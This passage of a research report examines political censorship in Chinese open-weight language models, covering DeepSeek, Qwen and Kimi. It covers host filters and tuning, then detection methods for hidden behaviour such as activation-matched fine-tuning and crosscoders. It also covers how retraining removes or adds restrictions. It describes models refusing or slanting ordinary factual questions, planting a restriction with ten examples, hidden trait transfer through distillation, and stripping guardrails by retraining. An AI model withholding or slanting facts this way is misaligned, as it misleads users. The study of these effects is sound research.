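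R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it left the reasoning empty. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the other 2.7%. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed almost all of the restrictions. The example refusal in the paper matches, word for word, the refusal that Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 times from DeepSeek-V3, so the two models probably learned it from similar tuning data.

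R1 restricted all 10,030 prompts only because the researchers had selected prompts that it restricted. To measure the rate more fairly, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every answer on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the answers on 86. The rate was lower for some famous subjects, such as the Dalai Lama (77%) and the Great Leap Forward (67%).

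Naseh and colleagues then gave the original 10,030 prompts to other DeepSeek models:

| Model | Stock answers (%) | Refusals (%) | All restricted replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 100 (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.9 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| Four R1 distillations based on Qwen | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Two R1 distillations based on Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

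For the distilled models, the totals include replies in which the model wrote some reasoning before it refused or gave a stock answer.

The researchers ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud, away from DeepSeek's servers, so its 13.4% is evidence of restrictions in the weights. Post-training probably accounts for much of the gap between V3 and R1, because DeepSeek built both models from V3-Base and they share the same pretraining data. Some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts, since any model would look less restricted than R1 on a set that R1 had failed completely. But R1 also restricted most of its answers to the 2,880 new questions, which nobody had selected because R1 failed them.

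DeepSeek made the distilled models by training six smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1. They learned R1's skill at maths and code but almost none of its political restrictions, most likely because the samples contained few political questions. Most of the restricted replies they did give concerned Tiananmen, so the samples may have included a few restricted replies on that subject.

Yadav and colleagues got a different result for the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama, which refused 11.8% of their milder political prompts. But their prompts covered many countries, and Meta's own tuning of Llama may have caused some of those refusals. Naseh and colleagues looked only for refusals and stock answers, so they would have missed a subtler slant.

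To see how easily tuning can add a restriction, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan:

| Examples added | Type of example | Restricted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stock answers, chosen at random | 82.0 |
| 10 | Stock answers, chosen for variety | 84.5 |
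| 10 | The same refusal each time | 98.5 |
| 30 | Stock answers, chosen at random | 95.5 |

Ten examples made up only 1% of the training data. The model's scores on maths and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't notice the restriction. The model also began to restrict answers on Chinese political subjects that the examples didn't cover, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

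This shows that a very small amount of tuning can be enough, but not that DeepSeek restricted R1 in this way. The starting model was also Chinese and already tuned. If it already had leanings on Taiwan, the ten examples may not have had to change it as much as they would a model without such leanings.

### Tuning or pretraining?

Comparing a base model with its instruct version should separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining, but the two also process ordinary conversations differently. A method called activation-matched fine-tuning tries to remove those ordinary differences first. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed it to find hidden behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for. Applied to a base model and its instruct version, it works like this:

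1. Run the instruct model on several thousand ordinary chat prompts and record its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt at each layer of the network.
2. Train the base model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the instruct model's.
3. Run both models on new prompts about many subjects. The researchers used 518 groups of ten.
4. Measure the gap that remains for each group, and rank the groups by its size.

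The gap for a prompt x adds up the distances between the two models' activations h over all layers l:

gap(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(retrained base) − h_l(instruct)‖.

A second version of the score compares the directions of the activations and ignores their size. For both versions, the researchers express a group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its average gap exceeds that of harmless prompts. If harmless prompts have an average gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a group with an average of 18 has a z-score of 4.

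The method works because ordinary chats seldom touch on subjects such as Tiananmen. The retrained base model therefore learns the instruct model's general habits, but not any special treatment of those subjects. If the instruct model does treat one of them specially, the gap between the two models on that subject stays large.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the group of politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of 518 groups, with a z-score between 3.6 and 5.0, depending on the score used and the part of the paper. When the researchers repeated the procedure with base and instruct versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below average. The gap is therefore specific to Qwen and doesn't appear whenever a base model imitates its instruct version. The most natural explanation is that Alibaba's post-training changed how the model handles these topics.

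The result was much weaker for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, an early model unrelated to R1. The Chinese topics had z-scores of 0.85 and 1.76 on the two measures, and they ranked in the top 5% of groups but not in the top ten. The paper's appendix describes this DeepSeek model as a base checkpoint. If that is right, DeepSeek's main post-training can't have caused even this weak signal.

The paper is also inconsistent about which Qwen2.5 model it tested. One part of the appendix lists Qwen2.5 among the base models tested, while another lists the instruct model. The second description fits the paper's procedure, in which the base model learns to imitate the instruct model.

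Haselhorst and colleagues are also inconsistent about how much the result proves. In one passage, they express high confidence that somebody deliberately trained the behaviour in. In their discussion of limitations, they accept that comparing base and instruct models can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of post-training. The more cautious view is right, because safety training on protests or violence, for instance, could change how a model handles Chinese politics even if nobody meant to target China.

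They acknowledge several other limits. The signal was weaker than in any of the eight models with deliberately planted backdoors. They tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and generally ran each experiment once. Claude wrote the test prompts, all in English, and rated their relevance. Two models with different tuning will also normally differ on sensitive prompts because they handle refusals differently.

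The method doesn't examine the models' answers, so a large gap means that the instruct model processes a subject differently, but the cause could be a refusal, an official position or more caution. The method also can't detect anything the two models share, because it only looks for differences. If Qwen's base had already absorbed official phrasing from its pretraining data, and tuning didn't change it, the gap would be zero. The Qwen result is therefore evidence that tuning contributes, but it doesn't show how much pretraining does.

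### State media in the pretraining data

In a July 2026 article in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues reported finding a good deal of Chinese state-coordinated media in openly available Chinese-language training data. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable.

That experiment matters because it changed the training data and measured the effect. Without such a change, a favourable answer in Chinese could just reflect what people who write in Chinese tend to think. But the researchers gave an existing model extra training on state media articles, which may have a stronger effect than the same articles would if they were scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text. So the experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the slant in Qwen or DeepSeek comes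 from state media.

American models provide some indirect evidence that the data plays a part. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China's government in simplified Chinese than in English. American companies have no obvious reason to train that difference in, so the Chinese text they use is a more likely cause. Their filters and preference training may also add to the effect if they work less well in Chinese.

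Developers could also restrict a model by leaving material out of its pretraining data, as the 2025 standard requires. The blocked conversations suggest that DeepSeek had not removed most knowledge of sensitive subjects from V3. The service searched the web in only about 15% of the conversations that got past the input filter. When it didn't search, it still cut off 11.7% of the answers as the model wrote them. In those cases, the model had evidently learned enough in training to write something that triggered the filter. It may still have gaps on more obscure subjects.

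If pretraining data mostly affects what a model knows and how favourably it describes a subject, it poorly explains R1's empty reasoning and fixed refusals, which look like answers someone taught the model to give.

### Features found in one model but not in another

Researchers can also look for restrictions by comparing the concepts that two models represent internally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different developers, which have different architectures and split text into different tokens.

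They run both models on the same text and record activations from the middle layers. They train a separate program, called a crosscoder, to rebuild each model's activations as a sum of a small number of "features". Each feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Their crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time.

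An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that the two models share, because a shared feature helps to rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the features into three groups in advance:

model A's activations ≈ features only for A + shared features

model B's activations ≈ features only for B + shared features.

The crosscoder can't use A's own features to rebuild B's activations, so it has room to describe what is peculiar to A. The researchers then test a feature by turning it up or down while the model writes, and checking whether the answers change as expected. They made two comparisons:

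| Models compared | Feature found | In which model | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | Strengthens or weakens censorship and official positions |
| The same two | American exceptionalism | Llama | Turning it up produces claims of American superiority |
| gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text | gpt-oss | Switches the refusal on or off |

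The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning down the American feature in Llama had no interpretable effect.

This is good evidence that the weights contain something that controls these answers, since a host's filter can't respond to a change inside the model. It also covers an American political slant, which tests built around Chinese censorship would miss. But "only in Qwen" is less certain than it sounds, because in a test on artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the features unique to one model than older methods did, but generally also raised more false alarms.

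A crosscoder comparison of two finished models can't show when either of them learned a feature. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining data, their tuning and much else, any of which could have produced the party feature. DeepSeek, for example, made its model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on the outputs of a newer R1, so the model's party feature could have come from Alibaba's pretraining or from R1's outputs.

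Researchers could narrow down the feature's source by comparing Qwen3-8B with its base model, which Alibaba has published. If the feature were missing from the base, tuning would be the likely source. If the base had it too, they would still need to check whether tuning had made it stronger, as it did with the attention heads in Llama that pass on a user's opinion. Outsiders can't run this test on the copyright feature in gpt-oss because they don't have its base model.

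### How much each place contributes

The hosting service's role is the best established of the three. Filters on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own services caused most of the outright blocks that researchers could trace, and running the weights elsewhere avoids those filters. Doing so removed most of the blocking for DeepSeek-V3, but a great deal remained for R1.

Tuning is the most likely source of the political restrictions that remained in R1, given the model's fixed replies, its difference from V3 and how few examples it takes to add a restriction. The Qwen2.5 result also suggests tuning as the source, though less strongly. Nobody has yet reliably measured what share of the restrictions comes from tuning in either model.

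State media in the training data can make answers more favourable to a government, but these studies don't show how large this effect is in any particular release. There is little sign that data filtering has kept the models from learning about the best-known sensitive events.

More direct comparisons could turn these judgements into measurements, and the first three below need only checkpoints that are already public:

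| Comparison | What stays the same | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on DeepSeek's server and on a private machine | Weights and prompts | The host's filters and system prompt |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, V3 and R1 | Pretraining | What each round of post-training added |
| Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B, in Chinese and English | Pretraining | Alibaba's post-training, by language |
| Two small models, one pretrained without state media | Everything except that data | The effect of state media |

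Base models rarely refuse, so comparing refusal rates alone would almost always suggest that political restrictions come from tuning. Researchers would also have to score the content of the answers, including omissions and official phrasing. They would need to try several prompt layouts and check whether the base model was trained on instruction data, which could already include restricted answers from an earlier chat model.

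## Do restrictions persist when others retrain and republish a model?

Political restrictions can survive when someone retrains a model for another purpose, but companies that tried to remove them have mostly succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case, because three groups have retrained it to change its political answers. Microsoft and the American AI search company Perplexity each wanted it to answer questions it had avoided. The Chinese company Huawei, working with Zhejiang University, wanted it to avoid more of them.

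### Three retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Perplexity | Microsoft | Huawei and Zhejiang University |
| Announced | February 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Aim | Answer on subjects that China censors | The same, and refuse more harmful requests | Block political and other content that Chinese rules forbid |
| Training | 40,000 prompts with factual answers | About 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety | Post-training against 14 kinds of threat |
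| Political result | 100% of answers rated uncensored | Answered 99.3% of prompts | "Nearly 100%" success at blocking |
| Other abilities | Almost unchanged, but worse at maths in Chinese | About the same as R1 | About 1% worse |
| Harmful requests | No figure from Perplexity | Harmful output at least halved | Over 40% success against jailbreaks |
| Source of the figures | Perplexity and Microsoft | Microsoft | Huawei |

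Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, according to its model card, *R1 1776*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then collected prompts on those topics and trained R1 on factual answers to them, each with reasoning in R1's usual style. Besides stopping the model from refusing, this training supplies facts, so it could fill some gaps if DeepSeek had left material out of the pretraining data.

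eWeek describes how the two models answered a question about what Taiwan's independence might do to Nvidia's share price. R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 discussed the financial risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks on American companies.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, using human and AI judges, and reported that none of the answers were censored, compared with about 85% for the original R1. Perplexity also chose the training topics, so its test prompts probably resembled the training data. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of the prompts in Microsoft's test, which is a better check because Microsoft had its own version to promote and no reason to favor Perplexity's.

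Perplexity's figures for other models depend heavily on its definition of censorship. Perplexity found that DeepSeek-V3 censored its replies to about 73% of the prompts, while Naseh and colleagues, using different prompts, found restrictions in only 13.4% of V3's replies. Perplexity's judges looked for evasive answers as well as outright censorship.

### Microsoft's version and safety refusals

*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version of R1. Microsoft wrote questions on blocked topics, translated them into several languages, and generated the answers with R1 and its own models. It tested the result on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages.

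One example is the question "What are the pros and cons of population control?", which doesn't mention China. R1 praised the Chinese government's population policies and their contribution to "the Chinese Dream", but gave no pros or cons. MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 both listed arguments for and against, including the harm done by forced sterilisation.

In its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft gives 99.3% as the share of test prompts that its version of R1 "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked". Microsoft also reports that this version answered 2.2 times as many prompts as R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. This is odd, because Microsoft describes the test prompts as ones that R1 had blocked. R1 may block a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, or Microsoft may have included related prompts that R1 had never blocked.

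Microsoft also had an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it addressed the question. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776, whose answers Microsoft considered factual but formulaic. Neither company's measures would detect a slant in the other direction, such as a relevant, uncensored answer that repeats the American government's view of a dispute.

Both companies report that retraining barely affected R1's reasoning. The largest change Perplexity reported was a fall from 80.96% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a competition maths test. But Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become much worse at school maths problems in Chinese. Perplexity would have missed this because the four public benchmarks it used are in English. A company that retrains a model on Chinese politics therefore needs to check the model's other abilities in Chinese.

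Microsoft took its safety examples from the data that Ai2 had assembled for Tülu 3. To measure their effect, Microsoft gave 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, to R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1. A separate classifier checked both the reasoning and the final answers. MAI-DS-R1 produced at most half as much harmful content as either of the other two. Microsoft removed most political refusals while strengthening safety refusals, so the two can change in opposite directions.

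Some of the improvement may have little to do with dangerous requests. HarmBench also includes requests for copyrighted text, and in one of Microsoft's examples MAI-DS-R1 declined to print a song's lyrics while the other two models tried to. In another example, about stealing cars, MAI-DS-R1 opened with a refusal but then described many of the same weaknesses in older cars as the other models, so the answers were more alike than their first sentences.

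### Huawei's more restricted version

Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe on its WeChat account. Baptista of Reuters reports that Huawei trained the model on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips and that DeepSeek was apparently not involved. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics.

It is hard to tell how much of this success is new. By Perplexity's count, R1 already avoided about 85% of such questions. It also tended to give official answers instead of refusing, and it is unclear whether those count as preventing discussion. The success figure also doesn't measure how many harmless questions the new model refuses.

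The restrictions are much weaker when users try to get around them. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that the model was nearly 100% successful against 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40% successful against jailbreaks. Huawei estimates that the model lost about 1% of R1's performance, according to Gizmodo.

All three projects suggest that the last developer to train a model has a lot of control over its political answers, whether that developer adds restrictions or removes them. They don't show how much training this takes. Naseh and colleagues added a restriction on Taiwan to a Qwen model with ten examples. Perplexity and Microsoft used tens or hundreds of thousands of examples to remove restrictions on many subjects in several languages, though fewer might have been enough.

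### Retraining for another purpose

Most people who retrain a model want to improve its Japanese, its coding or its knowledge of an industry, not to change its politics. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined whether restrictions persist after this kind of retraining. They found 19 open-weight models that six Japanese companies had made from Qwen or DeepSeek, and tested four of the Qwen-based ones. This is the most independent test of derivative releases described here, because Ito and Takaguchi had no model of their own to promote.

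The researchers asked each model 300 questions in Chinese from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote for China's safety assessment. The questions were about overthrowing the government, harming national security and dividing the country. The researchers then searched the answers for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot answer", and disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model".

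| Models | Answers with a refusal or disclaimer (%) |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7 |
| Japanese derivative A | 0 |
| Japanese derivative B | 0 |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0 |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7 |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8 |

Derivative D refused or hedged almost as often as the average Chinese model. Political positions also survived in C, which answered a question about Taiwan's democratic movement by describing Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China". A search for refusals would miss that statement. The researchers also read individual answers from A and B and concluded that these models had lost much of their political character.

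These percentages don't measure political restriction alone. One question, for example, asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse because of the disinformation. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions, more than C did. Some Chinese models refused very few questions, and one from Baichuan refused none.

Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two derivatives kept their restrictions and two lost them. The developers of all four models had continued pretraining on Japanese text. The difference may come from the starting checkpoint, since a company that began with a Qwen instruct model rather than a base model would have inherited Alibaba's post-training. Japanese companies have used both, but the researchers did not name the four models, so readers can't check this explanation.

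A derivative's label may also hide its origin. Some of the 19 models appear as "domestic base models" in Japanese government-backed projects. A buyer who took that label to mean the model was trained from scratch in Japan would have no reason to test it for Chinese political restrictions.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The American company Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also started from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it chose the model after comparing candidates' programming knowledge, efficiency, and ability to predict Cursor's own code and keep track of a program's state.

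Cursor continued pretraining K2.5 on a large dataset that was mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated editing sessions, rewarding correct code, good style and clear communication. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor followed the same approach for the next version, Composer 2.5, which also started from K2.5.

This training did not target K2.5's political answers, and K2.5 is one of the models that CEIAS found answering questions about other countries with China's position. Training on code might leave that behavior intact or weaken it by accident. Cursor measured Composer 2's coding ability, and there appears to be no published test of the model for political restrictions.

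The starting checkpoint can also affect whether restrictions persist. Cursor calls K2.5 its "base model", which could mean the model it started from rather than a pretrained-only checkpoint. If Cursor used the instruct checkpoint, it also inherited Moonshot's post-training, which is a more likely source of refusals and fixed political answers than pretraining.

Most programmers will never ask Composer 2 about Taiwan, but a restriction could still show up in their work, for instance if the model wrote a sign-up form whose country list labelled Taiwan a province of China. The editor may reduce the problem, since Ozerov found that Chinese models tended to agree less with official positions inside coding-agent software. Outsiders could test Composer 2 by asking it political questions in Cursor's editor, but this would test Cursor's system prompt along with the weights.

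Moonshot publicly confirmed the connection only after others had reported it. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Semafor reports that Cursor faced criticism for using the model. Disclosing a model's origin helps customers know which restrictions to test for.

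### A distillation test with DeepSeek V4 Flash

Companies can also train a different model on a Chinese model's outputs instead of starting from its weights. The American company CTGT tested whether this transfers political restrictions. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla (username cgorlla), described the work on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

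The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. CTGT wanted the student to get better at financial reasoning, such as pricing options and working out the present value of future cash. In much distillation, a student learns to imitate the teacher's complete answers. CTGT gave the teacher a smaller role, as Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* explains:

1. The student tries a finance problem and gets it wrong.
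2. CTGT finds the first mistake in its reasoning.
3. The teacher writes a short hint, which CTGT inserts at that point.
4. The student continues from the hint, and CTGT trains it on roughly the next 100 tokens.

Training minimised the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which compares the student's probability q for each token with a target probability p. It penalises the student most for favouring tokens with a low target probability. CTGT trained a comparison model in the same way, except that gpt-oss-120b wrote its own hints, so any difference between the two students should come from DeepSeek's hints.

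For the political test, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was about a sensitive Chinese subject and the other about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored how fully each answer dealt with the relevant facts, from 0 to 100. CTGT then calculated

avoidance = 100 − average score

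gap = avoidance on the Chinese subject − avoidance on the other subject.

If a model scored 30 on the Great Leap Forward and 75 on the Holodomor, its avoidance scores would be 70 and 25, a gap of 45. A model that is vague about every famine would have a gap near zero, so comparing paired events distinguishes a restriction on discussing China from general caution or ignorance.

| Model | Avoidance, Chinese subjects | Avoidance, other subjects | Gap |
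|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | 45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The figures in the table are Penligent's and cover the core political pairs. The gap moved by 1.8 points, which doesn't quite match Gorlla's statement that every student stayed within one point of its starting model. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the movement was tiny compared with the teacher's gap and in the opposite direction.

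The measurement is fairly good. The AI judges' scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 scores from humans. If the judges were all somewhat too strict or too lenient, subtracting one score from the other would remove most of that error. CTGT ran the weights itself because OpenRouter blocked some of the prompts, so DeepSeek's host filter did not cause the teacher's gap. CTGT also published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test on different models.

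### Why other training data could give a different result

CTGT's result applies to a narrow case. The training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects, and the result is based on only 220 training prompts and 176 examples in which the student continued from a hint. One commenter on Gorlla's post compared it to training a model on forestry and then finding that it hadn't learned censorship. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that even an expected result needs supporting data.

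Training on a teacher model's outputs can pass on traits that aren't apparent in those outputs. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers gave a teacher a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers developed the same preference. This worked reliably only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or closely related ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, the pair CTGT chose, don't, so hidden transfer between them was unlikely. CTGT plans to pair a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, which would be a harder test.

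Complete answers to general questions would also give the student model more to imitate than short hints about finance. R1's answer on population control shows how restrictions could get into such a dataset. The question doesn't mention China, so a company that filtered out every prompt about Chinese politics would probably keep it, and the student would be trained on an answer praising the Communist Party.

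Financial data on other subjects could cause the same problem. Gorlla told Semafor that financial firms worry about how a model with inherited censorship would describe risk in China's property market. The problems in CTGT's data were mostly calculations, which have the same answer in any country, but a student model trained on DeepSeek's written assessments of Chinese property companies might learn to play down the risks.

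Retraining a model on openly political data almost certainly can change its political answers. In the *Nature* study of state media, researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had previously called China an autocracy. After the retraining, it described China as democratic and used the party's own term, "people's democracy". Naseh and colleagues' results fit this pattern. R1's restrictions barely reached the models DeepSeek distilled mainly for maths and code, but a few restricted answers were enough to transfer the restrictions.

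CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to banks and other regulated companies. It told Semafor that the models it sells don't use Chinese models. It didn't need DeepSeek for its finance model, because a student model that generated its own hints did about as well as one that used DeepSeek. CTGT chose to offer the 120-billion-parameter version trained on its own hints.

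Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, may be a larger example of an American model trained on a Chinese model's output. The company reportedly used data generated by a Kimi model early in Inkling's post-training. Inkling is in the lower half of Ozerov's ranking, which suggests that any Kimi data did not make it strongly pro-China. Only a comparison with a version trained without the data could show whether it had a smaller effect.

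### The American dispute over Chinese open models

CTGT published its study while the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Gorlla says officials worry less about a model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square than about the long-term effect of millions of Americans using models that reflect Beijing's worldview. Semafor also reports a fear that hidden backdoors could send users' information elsewhere, though nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

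The argument for limits is based on how widely people use these models and how far the restrictions reach. Ito and Takaguchi counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by August 2025. CEIAS found official Chinese messaging in answers about countries with all kinds of governments and relations with China, so users can encounter it without asking about China. The Japanese derivatives show that a company can retrain a model, sell it under a local name and still unintentionally pass on some of its political answers.

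Opponents of a ban reply that anyone can test and change downloaded weights. "These are raw materials. It's software," Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and Apple's former chief privacy officer, told Semafor. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 support her point, since two American companies each removed most of R1's measured restrictions within three months of its release. A company worried about a particular model could do the same or buy a modified version.

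But retraining a model only helps people who use the retrained version. By January 2026, OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page showed that no company had served the model there since 12 December 2025. Newer models had made R1 less attractive by then, so the lack of hosting doesn't prove that users didn't care about its restrictions. Still, somebody has to repeat the retraining for each new model, and most companies that build on Chinese weights are more likely to spend their money on coding or finance.

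A ban on Chinese models also wouldn't remove every answer that favours China's government. The *Nature* researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. According to Fortune, the Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no consistent difference. These models are already sold in the United States, though people who use them only in English would be less affected.

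Another problem with the case for retraining, according to Semafor, is that if political censorship is easy to remove from a model, so are other guardrails, including those against hacking. By that reasoning, the kind of retraining that produced R1 1776, which some people cite as a reason not to worry about Chinese models, could also remove the safety training from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss. CTGT's study didn't test safety refusals, so it can't show whether this is true.

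The comparison fits only refusals trained into a model that still has the underlying knowledge. Filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is harder to undo, partly because the missing material is hard to obtain. Facts about Tiananmen are easy to find and legal to publish in most countries, so even if a developer had filtered them out, a company like Perplexity could train them back in.
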